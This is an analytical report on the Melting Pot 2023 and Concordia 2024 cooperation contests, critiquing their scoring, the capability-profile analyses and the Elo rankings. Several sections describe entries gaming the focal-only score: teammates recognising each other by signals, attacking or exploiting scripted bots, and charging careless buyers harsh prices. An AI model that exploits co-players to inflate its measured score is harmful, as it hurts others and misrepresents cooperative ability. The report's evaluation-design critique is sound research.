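| Background mean | 30 | 0 |
| Whole-population mean | 30 | 30 |
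| Equality | 1 | 0.67 |
| Lowest return | 30 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 30 | 11.8 |

The sum of returns, the organisers' own measure of welfare, doesn't change, because the walls keep producing reward after other players claim them. In the real game the total would probably fall a little, since attackers destroy some walls and others go unclaimed for a while. But that fall would reflect the destroyed walls and the lost time, not the third player's lost reward.

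Another team with hand-written rules, monkey_king, was less aggressive early. Its agents painted their own rooms and then stood guard, retaliating if someone painted over their walls or broke in. From step 100 they also took unclaimed walls next door. After step 200, if most of the walls in the room above were unclaimed, they invaded it and attacked its occupants. A quiet neighbour that had claimed its own walls was therefore safer with monkey_king's agents than with the winner's, but a bot that did nothing was likely to become a target.

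### Lining up in Clean Up

Recognition served a different purpose in Clean Up. The monkey_king agents spent the first 30 steps walking to the place where the river meets the grass. They formed a line there in order of arrival and stood still. Each agent could then count its teammates and take a role:

- With two focal agents, one cleaned when necessary and the other ate.
- With three, one cleaned permanently and two ate.
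- With four or more, one cleaned permanently, one cleaned when necessary and the rest ate.

If a bot knocked an agent out of play before it reached the line, that agent cleaned when necessary.

Melting Pot's designers deliberately created a problem by having the evaluator draw focal agents at random, and the line solved it. By assigning roles after the draw, a group of two or more could ensure that at least one agent was ready to clean. This is useful cooperation within a team and doesn't depend on harming anyone.

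The same arrangement can also shift work onto the background agents. In a scenario described in the appendix, the background agents start cleaning when a focal agent does. The focal agents line up to identify each other, get the background agents cleaning, and then eat apples all the time.

Marlshmallows' rules allowed such a handover. Its agents lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two closest to the water became cleaners. One left to eat if it had seen at least two other players in the water during the previous 20 steps, and the other if it had seen at least three. They also left if they had seen no dirt for 20 steps. They returned to cleaning only after seeing no apples for three steps. Because the rule counted any player in the water, bots that started cleaning could free the focal agents to eat.

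The organisers say this behaviour isn't necessarily antisocial. The bots' cleaning can produce apples that wouldn't otherwise exist, and the whole-population total counts those apples no matter who eats them. The bots' own returns would show whether they got a share, and a count of each player's cleaning would show who did the work.

### The ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma

MeltingTeam, which finished among the top six, said the ideal approach to the prisoner's dilemma arena was to cooperate with focal agents and defect on background agents. But the team found it hard to tell the two apart from the images that agents received.

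The team therefore trained its agents simply to cooperate, because this generally gave a higher mean focal return than constant defection. In training, the agents received 3 points for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other outcome. The team also penalised agents for taking more than one resource, since some had been hoarding them and leaving others unable to play.

The eight-player example explains this choice. When seven focal agents play with one unconditional cooperator, recognising teammates gains each focal agent only 2 points, while cooperating rather than defecting gains it 10. A team that couldn't recognise its own members still had a strong reason to cooperate, and the outsider benefited from the team's inability to tell members from non-members.

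Recognition would also have been worth 2 points in the example with six focal agents and two defectors, but there it would have protected the team from exploitation. Defecting on everyone outside the team treats both cases the same way. The monkey_king agents responded to how other agents behaved, so they didn't need to know who belonged to their team. They sought cooperation and switched to defection after repeated defections against them.

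The runner-up was the team that the appendix calls rookie. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*, its members, Qin, Deng and Deng (2024), also wanted to cooperate with focal players and defect on the others at least some of the time. They gave each agent one fixed strategy, either cooperation or defection, and prevented defectors from starting interactions so that they would not harm teammates.

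The team explains in the appendix that bots which tolerate a limited number of defections encouraged it to defect. Retaliating only after a second defection protects a bot from repeated exploitation, but another player can still defect once and gain 2 extra points without later punishment.

Marlshmallows' policy was cruder. Its agents preferred red resources, which stand for defection, took green ones if they saw no red, and confronted the nearest available player, even a teammate. Marlshmallows won the contest but was the weakest in this game among the eight entries Trivedi and colleagues profiled. Focal scoring should produce this result when agents defect against their own teammates. However, Qin and colleagues thought the teams' scores in this game were hard to distinguish, so the penalty may have been small.

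### Were hand-written rules the problem?

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons from the contest, one of which was that hand-written policies fitted the focal score more closely than learned policies did. The organisers had assumed that reinforcement learning entries wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and hadn't accounted for hand-written entries.

Their assumption makes sense for agents trained only by self-play, because an agent that has never encountered an outsider has had no chance to learn to treat one differently. But many of the learning-based entries also included a good deal of human design.

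Qin and colleagues combined a neural network that estimated the value of each action with what they called prior strategies. In Territory: Rooms, one prior strategy made each agent begin by colouring only the middle walls in the four directions, so that teammates could recognise it. The agents then tried to take over other players' territory. The researchers wrote that agents in this game should be "extremely aggressive" and credited recognition with preventing fights within the team. They trained a single agent in this game with no background players, so it couldn't have learned the signal by meeting outsiders.

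Other teams rewarded aggression during training. Tess-v1 gave its agents 1 point for removing another player in Territory: Rooms and 0.75 for capturing a wall. MeltingTeam also rewarded zapping in one stage of training, although it penalised agents for using their beams and for getting hit.

The organisers may still be right that background returns were lowest with hand-written policies. A designer who writes every rule can use a recognition signal reliably and refine it after each test. But banning hand-written policies wouldn't have stopped the runner-up from combining recognition with learning, or Tess-v1 from rewarding agents for removing others. The score created the incentive, and designers of both hand-written and learned policies responded to it.

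### Strong games and weak games

The organisers also concluded that they should have ranked teams on their scores in each game, so that no team could win by excelling in only a few. The top two teams had done very well in some games and badly in others.

AIcrowd's formula already gave the four games equal weight, so the remedy has to be a different way of combining the scores. Scores can rise above 1 with no fixed limit, so one outstanding result can make up for several poor ones. Suppose one team scores 3.0 in one game and 0.6 in the other three, while another scores 1.1 in all four. The first team has the higher average, 1.2 to 1.1, although the second does better in three games. Ranking the teams within each game and then averaging the ranks would reverse their order.

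Such a ranking might well have changed the top places, but it still would not have counted the bots' returns. A team that exploited the bots in all four games would do well under either rule.

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the uneven results to teams fitting their training to particular games. Qin and colleagues, the runners-up, did best in Clean Up and Territory: Rooms. They blamed a software mistake for their poor result in Allelopathic Harvest. They had planned to identify teammates by turning them blue when the berries were all one colour, but discovered on the last day that their software had swapped the codes for red and blue.

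The organisers also suspected that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones. They had drawn both sets from the same distribution, and during the practice phase teams received scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios. Teams could submit twice a day and adjust their agents between submissions. Trivedi and colleagues attribute much of the hand-written policies' success to this sort of repeated adjustment.

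More varied bots would make it harder to tune a policy to particular opponents, but they wouldn't stop teammates from recognizing each other by signals, which depend only on how the teammates behave. If anything, a bot with unfamiliar habits would be easier to identify as an outsider.

### Which score would have changed the ranking?

The organisers also concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour. They recommended that future contests study background return, a measure that Agapiou and colleagues, several of whom were among the organisers, had proposed before the contest.

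Which measures a contest adds makes a large difference. Suppose entry A earns $\Delta F$ more per focal agent than entry B, but leaves each bot $\Delta B$ worse off. With $m$ focal agents among $N$ players, the whole-population mean puts B ahead only if

$$\frac{\Delta B}{\Delta F} > \frac{m}{N-m} .$$

With one visitor and eight bots in Territory: Rooms, B moves ahead if each bot loses more than an eighth of a point for every point the visitor gains. With eight residents and one bot, the bot has to lose more than 8 points for every point each resident gains. Summing everyone's returns would therefore change rankings much more easily in visitor mode. But in-group coordination requires at least two focal agents and is most powerful when they are the majority, which is when the bots have the least weight in the sum. In the invented episode with two focal agents and one bot, the threshold is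 2. The bot loses 30 points while each focal agent gains 15, so both outcomes have the same total.

Given the organisers' comparison, scoring by background return would probably have lowered the ranks of many leading teams. Used alone, it would reward teams that let aggressors take their land. Scoring by the lowest return would detect the removal of a productive bot, but it would be useless with a bot that does nothing, because the lowest return would be zero or less however the focal agents behaved.

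A better rule might rank teams by focal return but require them to leave peaceful bots at least as well off as a reference player would. The organisers would have to decide in advance which bots count as peaceful, and run each scenario with the reference player filling the focal slots. In Territory: Rooms, this rule would penalise an unprovoked attack on a productive neighbour but allow self-defence. Its main drawback is that the ranking would depend partly on the choice of reference player.

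The only alternative ranking in the appendix tests whether a few unusual results decided the contest. The organisers recalculated the scores using the interquartile mean over episodes, discarding the lowest and highest quarters and averaging the middle half. The teams stayed in the same order, but their scores were much closer together.

This is good evidence that the order didn't depend on a few lucky episodes. The smaller gaps suggest that extreme results had exaggerated the leaders' margins. But the interquartile mean still includes only focal returns. If a team removes a bot and earns 45 points in every episode, its ordinary mean and its interquartile mean are both 45, and neither reflects the effect on the bot. Similarly, the confidence intervals around the main scores, which barely overlapped, show that the teams differed reliably in focal return, but not how the teams earned it.

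### Is it wrong to exploit a scripted bot?

The entrants could reasonably defend what they did. The bots are programs with fixed policies, so taking their points harms nobody. The organisers published the scoring formula, let teams design agents as they wished and awarded prizes for the highest scores. Working out how an unfamiliar player behaves and using that to score more points is also a skill, and nobody would object to it in a zero-sum game.

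AIcrowd told entrants on its page that success required agents to "balance their individual interests with behaviours that benefit the group", even with unfamiliar partners. An agent that removes a harmless neighbour doesn't fit that description, whatever its score. The agent broke no rule, so the team deserved its prize, but the score isn't evidence of cooperative intelligence as the organisers defined it.

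Exploitation is also a problem for someone who cares only about the focal agents, because some of the returns that agents get from scripted bots wouldn't be available from people. A person who noticed that others had stopped cleaning would probably stop too, or demand a share of the apples. A bot keeps following its script, so an agent's score against it can overstate what the agent would earn elsewhere. Defecting on a known defector is different, because it would also make sense against a person who behaved the same way.

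The recognition signals would cause more trouble outside the contest. They work because every teammate runs the same code. A person who joined Territory: Rooms beside Marlshmallows' agents wouldn't know to turn and fire the claiming beam, so the agents would classify that person as a background player and attack once the person came within reach. Publishing the signal wouldn't fix this, since hostile players could copy it too.

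The organisers applied their experience to a contest for language-model agents the following year. This successor contest kept the resident and visitor modes and calculated scores for both the agents under test and their co-players (*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 2025).

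## Did the contest score track prosocial ability?

If the contest score measured cooperative intelligence, the top entries should have been especially good in scenarios that call for cooperation. Tešić and colleagues, who had all worked on the contest report, tested this using the final results. They estimated how well each entry handled demands such as reciprocity and forgiveness, and compared those estimates with its score.

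### Working back from scores to abilities

They used a measurement layout, a kind of statistical model that John Burden and colleagues introduced in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023). Researchers list what each task demands and write a formula that predicts a system's results from its abilities and those demands. They then estimate the abilities that best explain the observed results.

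The formula often starts from the difference between an ability $a$ and a demand $d$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}} .$$

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals demand, 73% when ability is 1 higher, and 27% when it is 1 lower.

Tešić and colleagues had only yes-or-no tags for each scenario, so they used a simpler formula in which every tag contributes one factor to the predicted score. If scenario $i$ carries tag $j$, the factor is the entry's ability $\theta_j$, a number between 0 and 1. If it doesn't, the factor is the entry's base chance $\rho$, which is the same for every absent tag. With $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 when the tag is present and 0 otherwise, the prediction is

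$$\Lambda_i = \prod_j \left[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\right].$$

Suppose there are only two tags, reciprocity and visitor, and an entry has these average scores:

| Tags on the scenario | Average score | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | Base chance = √0.81 = 0.9 |
| Reciprocity | 0.45 | Reciprocity ability = 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5 |
| Visitor | 0.72 | Visitor ability = 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8 |

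The model then predicts 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for a scenario with both tags, and a researcher can check that against new episodes.

Scores vary by chance, so the model gives a range of plausible values for each ability. The prior assumes that every ability value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and that the base chance is probably high. Bayesian inference then gives more weight to combinations of values that predict the observed scores well. The range is wide for tags that appear in few scenarios.

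### Sixteen tags cut to seven

The data covered 26 entries from 12 teams, each tested on the 51 hidden scenarios. Tešić and colleagues averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave 816 data points each for most entries and 204 each for the eight that ran for fewer episodes. They rescaled all scores to run from 0 to 1.

Trivedi and colleagues gave every scenario 16 tags. They refer readers to the appendix for an explanation of 12 of them, but the appendix doesn't explain them, so it's unclear how they decided that a scenario demands teaching or forgiveness.

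Some tags marked exactly the same scenarios. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism were one such group, and teaching and sanctioning were another. Tešić and colleagues kept one tag from each group, time pressure and teaching, but the data can't distinguish between tags in the same group. An entry with a high "teaching" ability could equally be good at sanctioning.

They also dropped six tags that weren't associated with lower scores among the 18 fully tested entries, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: prosocial newcomers, visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity. Visitor and time pressure describe test conditions more than concern for others, so "prosocial" is a loose name for the set.

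The filter could remove a tag that marks a real cooperative skill because the tag is associated with high scores. Contest scores are relative to the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines, so a scenario in which those earlier agents failed to cooperate can look easy for later ones. A tag that marked many such scenarios could be associated with high scores for that reason.

### Predicting scores from tags

A profile is useful only if it predicts something. Both teams compared their layouts with the simple average, which predicts an entry's mean score for every scenario, and with assessors, which are machine-learning models that predict scores from the tags without estimating abilities. An assessor can therefore be accurate, but it doesn't explain why an entry did well.

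Trivedi and colleagues had already used the ability-minus-demand formula to build a layout for eight of the entries. In the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the mean squared error averages 0.042 for the simple average, 0.025 for the layout and 0.012 for the assessor. The layout's error was about 40% lower than the simple average's, and the assessor's was about 70% lower. These figures come from small tests. The researchers held out only a tenth of the scenarios at a time, about five per entry, and repeated this three times.

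Tešić and colleagues found that their layouts and three assessors predicted scores more accurately than the simple average did for most entries. The exceptions were low-scoring entries, including at least one from Team 11. Two of the assessors were slightly more accurate than the layouts, and the third, an ordinary linear regression, was about as accurate. For several entries, none of the models predicted scores well, so the researchers interpreted profiles only where the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

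Their test was also easier than it sounds because they held out a fifth of the five-episode blocks instead of whole scenarios. Most scenarios probably appeared in both training and testing, so the result shows that the layouts can predict more episodes of familiar scenarios. This is less useful than predicting how an entry would do in a new scenario.

### The winner and two lower-scoring entries

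The table compares the winning entry, the hand-written policies of team Marlshmallows, with an entry from Team 4 and one from Team 11, which finished near the bottom of this group. The numbers are the model's average estimates.

| | Winner | Team 4 | Team 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Visitor | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Convention following | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
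| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Time pressure | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Teaching | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Forgiveness | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The winner has by far the highest visitor ability and the lowest reciprocity. Its 94% range for reciprocity is 0.38–0.45, compared with 0.76–0.91 for the Team 4 entry, so the gap is much larger than the uncertainty. Tešić and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. High scorers tended to be better at some things, but some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with prosocial newcomers. They found no significant differences in teaching, forgiveness or time pressure among the entries they interpreted, possibly because few scenarios carry some of these tags.

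The earlier profiles of eight entries give a similar result, although they mostly measure other things. Trivedi and colleagues estimated one ability for each of the four games and one each for resident mode, visitor mode, defence and flexibility. The winner was the worst of the eight in the prisoner's dilemma but very good in visitor mode, defence and flexibility. The Team 11 entry was poor in most abilities but the best at Allelopathic Harvest.

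Tešić and colleagues later dropped some of the tags, including defence and flexibility. Their profiles therefore leave out two of the winner's strengths and give a less favourable picture of it. Whether defending oneself is a cooperative ability is debatable, but Trivedi and colleagues had included it among the cooperative demands.

### Higher ability, same score

A higher ability in these profiles doesn't always mean a higher score in the scenarios that demand it. Putting the estimates into the formula gives the following predictions for scenarios with no more than one tag:

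| Tag on the scenario | Winner | Team 4 | Team 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Visitor | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Reciprocity | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The Team 11 entry has nearly twice the winner's ability with prosocial newcomers, but the model predicts about the same score for both. This is because the other six factors are base chances, and the winner's base chance is higher. The Team 11 entry's greater ability mainly means that it does no worse than usual when the prosocial tag is present, while the winner's score drops by half. The comparison is also shaky because Tešić and colleagues list the Team 11 entry among those for which the layout didn't beat the simple average.

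Team 4's advantage in reciprocity is more convincing, because both its ability and its predicted score are higher than the winner's. The advantage also fits how Marlshmallows' agents behaved in the prisoner's dilemma, where they preferred to defect regardless of whom they met.

### Did the top entries target easy scenarios?

Tešić and colleagues rely most on the base chance, which was higher for high scorers. They conclude that the leading entries plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability. They suspect that the problem wasn't limited to the winner's hand-written rules, because several learning-based entries also had high base chances.

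The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The base chance is described as an entry's chance of success when a scenario makes no demands, but the formula multiplies by it once for each absent tag. Most scenarios have few tags, so the base chance enters most predictions several times. An entry with a high average score will therefore usually get a high base chance, regardless of which scenarios it scored well in. Base chances range only from about 0.74 to 0.85, but that difference raises the predicted score in an untagged scenario from 0.12 to 0.33.

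The choice of tags also contributes, because the researchers kept only tags that were associated with lower scores among the 18 stronger entries. Those entries were therefore bound to do better, on the whole, where the tags were absent. The filter doesn't explain why some entries' scores fell more than others' when a tag was present, and those differences are the more informative part of the analysis.

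Even a real advantage in untagged scenarios wouldn't show that a team had aimed for them, because an agent that finds its way around the map quickly and avoids wasted actions will do well almost everywhere. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge such general competence as a possible explanation.

### Difficulty, games and uncertainty

Each layout uses one entry's results, which makes it hard to separate an ability from the difficulty of the scenarios. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), a later application of the method, describes a similar problem. There, researchers can't tell from a single agent's data whether a demand matters more or the agent is better at meeting it. A reciprocity ability of 0.42 could mean that reciprocity scenarios are hard for every entry. Comparing entries helps because they all faced the same scenarios.

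The game may also matter. In the 22 public scenarios, reciprocating bots appear only in Clean Up and the prisoner's dilemma. If the hidden scenarios are similar, an entry that plays the prisoner's dilemma badly for any reason, such as failing to find partners, would look bad at reciprocity. Trivedi and colleagues found that the three most useful features for predicting scores were Clean Up, Territory: Rooms and visitor mode. Tešić and colleagues left the games out for lack of data and list this as a limitation.

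Their ranges are probably too narrow for predicting behaviour in new scenarios. If three scenarios carry a tag, a fully tested entry contributes 48 blocks of episodes for that tag, and the model treats these as 48 separate pieces of evidence. More episodes make the average in those three scenarios more precise, but they provide little information about how the entry would behave in a fourth.

### Exploitation can count as ability

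The model receives only focal returns, so the bots' losses don't affect its estimates. If the eight-player scenario with one visitor and seven unconditional cooperators were tagged for visitor and reciprocity, the model would estimate both abilities to be higher in a visitor that defects than in one that cooperates.

This makes the winner's visitor ability of 0.97 hard to interpret. Of the 22 public scenarios, 12 put the focal agents in the minority, and in three of those the hosts are altruists, unconditional cooperators or bots that do nothing. In others the hosts are aggressive or retaliate, so a good visitor also needs to defend itself or adapt. The estimate combines these skills with any gain from exploiting tolerant hosts.

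### Recommendations for future contests

Tešić and colleagues recommend that organisers define the demands better, avoid duplicate tags and include enough scenarios with each tag. They would also like future models to include each game as a source of bias and to use the tags that were associated with higher scores, perhaps by inverting them.

They add that demands should ideally be associated with lower scores. This is a reasonable check on whether a tag describes something difficult, but using it to select tags after the contest makes the abilities included in the analysis depend on the entrants' strengths. Organisers could avoid this by fixing the tags and their definitions before seeing any results.

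Even with better tags, the analysis would leave out the bots' losses. The organisers had recorded background returns, and fitting the same model to them would show which demands each entry's co-players handled well or badly. An entry could then have a high visitor score for its own returns but a low one for its hosts' returns.

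## The Concordia contest for language-model agents

In the 2023 contest, teams with high focal returns had often left the bots with low returns. The organisers still ranked agents by their own results in the next contest, at NeurIPS 2024, but tried to choose scenarios in which exploitation wouldn't improve those results.

*The Concordia Contest*, the proposal for the event, replaced reinforcement learning agents with agents built on language models. These agents play in Concordia, a text-based simulation that works like a tabletop role-playing game. Each player reads a description of its situation and writes the action it will attempt. A Game Master program then determines what happens, describes the result to the players and calculates their scores.

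Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, because the organisers wanted to keep teams with bigger budgets from winning by using stronger models. Teams wrote the surrounding code that handled memory, calculations and prompts, and did not train models. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents for the final evaluation.

The contest had five games:

- **Pub Coordination:** friends choose which pub to visit. They have different favourites but want to end up together.
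- **Haggling:** merchants negotiate the price of fruit.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages or go to work.
- **State Formation:** the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to win over their own villagers.
- **Reality Show:** contestants talk and then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken.

The organisers varied the setting and the number of players, and kept 14 scenarios hidden for the evaluation. They again used both resident and visitor modes.

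### Scenarios meant to reward only mutual gain

The organisers reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They call a scenario "cooperation-eliciting" when a focal agent does well if and only if it takes advantage of opportunities for mutual gain.

The "only if" makes this stricter than the 2023 condition. It rules out the visit to seven unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, but allows a visit to hosts that retaliate against a defection for the rest of a long game.

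If every scenario met the new condition, an evaluator could treat a high focal return as good evidence that an agent had found a mutual gain, without checking the co-players' returns. But the evaluator still couldn't tell from the focal return how the players had divided the gain.

The background players and the game together determine whether a scenario meets the condition. The organisers based the background players on common patterns of human behaviour, including naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. Conditional cooperators can reduce the returns from exploitation, but naive altruists generally can't. The condition should therefore exclude a prisoner's dilemma with a naive altruist, unless other players punish the defector.

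### A formal score that counts cooperators

The organisers also proposed a score that covers everyone present. They divide the possible strategies in each game into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, and base a focal agent's score on the proportion of all players who play jointly cooperative strategies. If $C$ of the $N$ players do so, the simplest version is

$$s = \frac{C}{N} .$$

This score counts behaviour instead of returns. The organisers chose it partly to avoid comparing one player's welfare with another's. Such a comparison requires a common unit for their gains and losses. An agent also gets credit for persuading others to cooperate.

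In the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, a visitor among seven cooperators scores 1 if it cooperates and 7/8 if it defects. This correctly ranks cooperation higher, but only by 1/8. Among seven unconditional defectors, the visitor scores 1/8 if it cooperates and is exploited, and 0 if it defects to protect itself. This ranking is wrong, and the whole-population mean gives the same one. If "jointly" means that a lone cooperator doesn't count, both choices score 0.

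Selective cooperation is also hard to classify in a two-way division. If seven residents cooperate with one another and defect only against their guest, the evaluator has to classify their shared strategy as either cooperative or not. Classifying it as cooperative would give the group a perfect score even though the guest earns nothing.

### The payoffs behind the ranking

The organisers describe this protocol as an ideal and the contest as a practical version of it. They didn't report the proportion of cooperators for any scenario. According to their appendix, they based cooperation scores on individual returns, reasoning that agents had to cooperate skilfully to do well as individuals. A reward model built on a language model turned the outcome of each game into numbers.

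The Cooperative AI Foundation had announced a similar arrangement. It kept the 2023 definition of cooperative intelligence, which refers to social welfare, but planned to rank agents by their average returns.

The organisers' overview diagram shows the Game Master scoring co-players too, but the results give means only for the focal agents, so readers can't check whether the leading entries left their partners better or worse off.

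The case for using individual returns therefore depends on the scenarios. The organisers write that defecting "typically led to lower social welfare and reduced individual performance", but they don't report how often it did. They also acknowledge that the test scenarios contained multiple opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. Entrants were supposed to design agents that cooperate while avoiding irrational losses, but the score had no penalty for causing such losses to others.

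### A seller and a careless buyer

An invented haggling example shows what this leaves out. A focal agent sells a crate of apples that cost it 2 coins to a buyer who can resell it for 6. Any price between 2 and 6 benefits both. Suppose the rules allow prices from 1 to 7 coins, and the buyer carelessly accepts any of them.

The organisers rescaled each payoff so that the scenario's theoretical minimum became 0 and its theoretical maximum became 1. Here the seller's payoff can range from −1 to 5.

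| Outcome | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff | Mean of both | Seller's rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Sale at 4 coins | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Sale at 5.5 coins | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Sale at 7 coins | 5 | −1 | 2 | 1.00 |

The score does reward reaching an agreement, since any price above 2 coins beats no deal. Every extra coin for the seller comes from the buyer. At 5.5 coins the buyer still gains a little, so both sides benefit and the sale passes the "only if" test. At 7 coins the buyer would have been better off without the deal, yet this sale gets the highest score.

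Some people would call a sale at 5.5 coins ordinary bargaining. Whether it harms the buyer depends on the baseline, as with the Melting Pot bots. The buyer is half a coin better off than with no deal, but 1.5 coins worse off than with a seller who splits the gain evenly.

The whole-population mean is the same for all three sales because the price only moves coins from one player to the other. The proportion of cooperators would probably also be the same at 4 and 5.5 coins, since both players benefit from either deal. Only the buyer's own payoff clearly distinguishes a fair price from a harsh one.

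Resident mode weakens the incentive to push for a harsh price, because a team gains from one only when it trades with an outsider. If one team's agents play both buyer and seller, a higher price raises one focal payoff and lowers another by the same amount, so the team's mean depends only on whether its agents reach a deal.

The strike game has a different loophole. Suppose a raise requires four strikers, and four of the five workers are already striking. If the visitor is the fifth, it can go to work, earn a day's wages and still get the raise. It therefore earns more by free riding, even though all the workers gain from the strike. The contest organisers could close the loophole by making the visitor's participation necessary, or by having co-workers punish strikebreakers.

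### Scenarios with uncooperative partners

The organisers included some uncooperative background populations to test whether agents could adapt when their partners gave them no opportunity to cooperate. These scenarios don't fit the definition of cooperation-eliciting, since a focal agent can't do well in them by finding mutual gains.

Including such scenarios still makes sense, because an agent that lets everyone exploit it isn't a good cooperator. Focal scoring handles them better than the formal score does, since it penalises an agent for paying too much or striking alone. But an average over both kinds of scenario can't show whether an agent scored well by cooperating with willing partners or by driving a hard bargain with everyone.

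### Elo ratings

The organisers ranked entries mainly by Elo rating, a system developed for chess. They considered raw scores from differently randomised scenarios hard to compare. If players A and B have ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$, the usual formula for A's expected result is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_B-r_A)/400}} .$$

After each comparison, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ scales the change. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the first round the entries played alongside the organisers' background players, so a win presumably meant scoring higher than another entry in the same scenario.

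An entry called MegaMind led that round with 1588 points. The organisers' baseline, the rational agent, had 1477. On the usual scale, a gap of 111 points means MegaMind would beat the baseline about 65% of the time.

Elo ratings leave out co-players' welfare for two reasons. They are based on focal payoffs, so a seller who charges 5.5 coins beats one who charges 4, whatever happens to the buyers. They are also relative. One entry's gain is another's loss, so the average would stay the same even if every agent learned to make fairer deals or started cheating its partners. The 26 ratings in the first round average 1500, as do the six in the final.

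Elo also doesn't account for the size of a win. An entry that beats another by 0.01 in three scenarios and loses by 0.5 in a fourth wins three of the four comparisons, despite its much lower mean score.

### Ballots instead of ratings

The organisers checked the Elo order with methods from voting theory, treating each scenario as a ballot that ranks the entries by score. In Copeland's method, an entry gets a point for every rival it beats on a majority of ballots and half a point for a tie. Ranked pairs accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Iterative maximal lotteries finds the entry, or random mixture of entries, that no rival beats on balance, puts those entries at the top and repeats this with the rest. In a further check, the organisers treated each run of a game as a separate election instead of averaging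 the runs first.

The table gives positions in the first round by all five methods and in the final by Elo. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Entry | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Separate runs | Final (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 |
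| Rational baseline | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 |
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 |

These methods address weaknesses of Elo, such as its trouble with cycles, but they ignore the payoffs of the background players, who have no ballots. Raising or lowering all of those payoffs would not change any ballot or ranking.

### Five finalists and a baseline

The organisers refer to the finalists as the top five in some places and the top six in others. Both numbers come from the same table, which lists five entrants and the rational baseline. The baseline did not qualify by rank, since it was 16th on Elo in the first round, and the entrant in sixth place doesn't appear in the final. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a results post from March 2025, also names five entrants, three as winners and two as honourable mentions.

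In the final, the leading agents played with one another. The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground with other players while tracking its own expected profit. All four ranking methods used for the final produced the same top three in the same order.

MegaMind went from first place to last on Elo, below the baseline it had led by 111 points, although the voting methods put it fourth. It was designed to choose one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. It may have chosen well against the organisers' background players and badly against other finalists. The co-players' payoffs from the first round would help show whether it had led by making deals that benefited both sides or by taking from players that didn't resist.

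### Scores and weak spots

The average agent's rescaled score was 0.426. The scale uses fixed theoretical limits, so it doesn't depend on how other agents performed, which is an improvement on the ranges Melting Pot used. The organisers conclude that there is considerable room for progress, but the haggling example is a reason for caution, because an even split there scores 0.50 and a seller can score higher only by leaving the buyer with less than half of the gain. In Pub Coordination, where players mostly want the same thing, a low score is more likely to mean that everyone could have done better.

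Fifteen of the 25 entries ranked above the rational baseline on Elo. In a regression that accounted for differences between scenarios, only five scored significantly higher than the baseline.

Before the contest began, the organisers tagged each scenario with the skills they thought it required. The results therefore couldn't influence the tags, which avoided one problem with the 2023 analysis. The tags for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The organisers also estimated individual abilities from the scores, and found that the top agents differed from the baseline mainly in being better at persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

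The drop in scores suggests that the tags mark something difficult, and the organisers take it as a sign that the contest tested cooperation. However, they define negotiation scenarios as ones where agents must "achieve the best outcome possible for themselves" by communicating, which includes talking a buyer into paying 7 coins. Their definition of persuasion mentions cooperative intent, but the payoffs don't measure intent, so an agent gets the same credit for a given payoff whether it persuaded its partner to accept a good plan or a bad deal.

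Discouraging antisocial behaviour has the opposite problem. An agent that confronts a strikebreaker may protect all the workers, but its own payoff includes only its share of the benefit, minus anything it loses in the confrontation.

In a separate analysis that comes closer to examining how agents treated others, the organisers had a language model read game logs and rate agents on traits such as fairness, empathy and aggressiveness. They report that the ratings correlated with higher returns, which supports their view that cooperation was rewarded. But the ratings are a model's assessment of the dialogue, and a seller can speak politely while still charging 7 coins.

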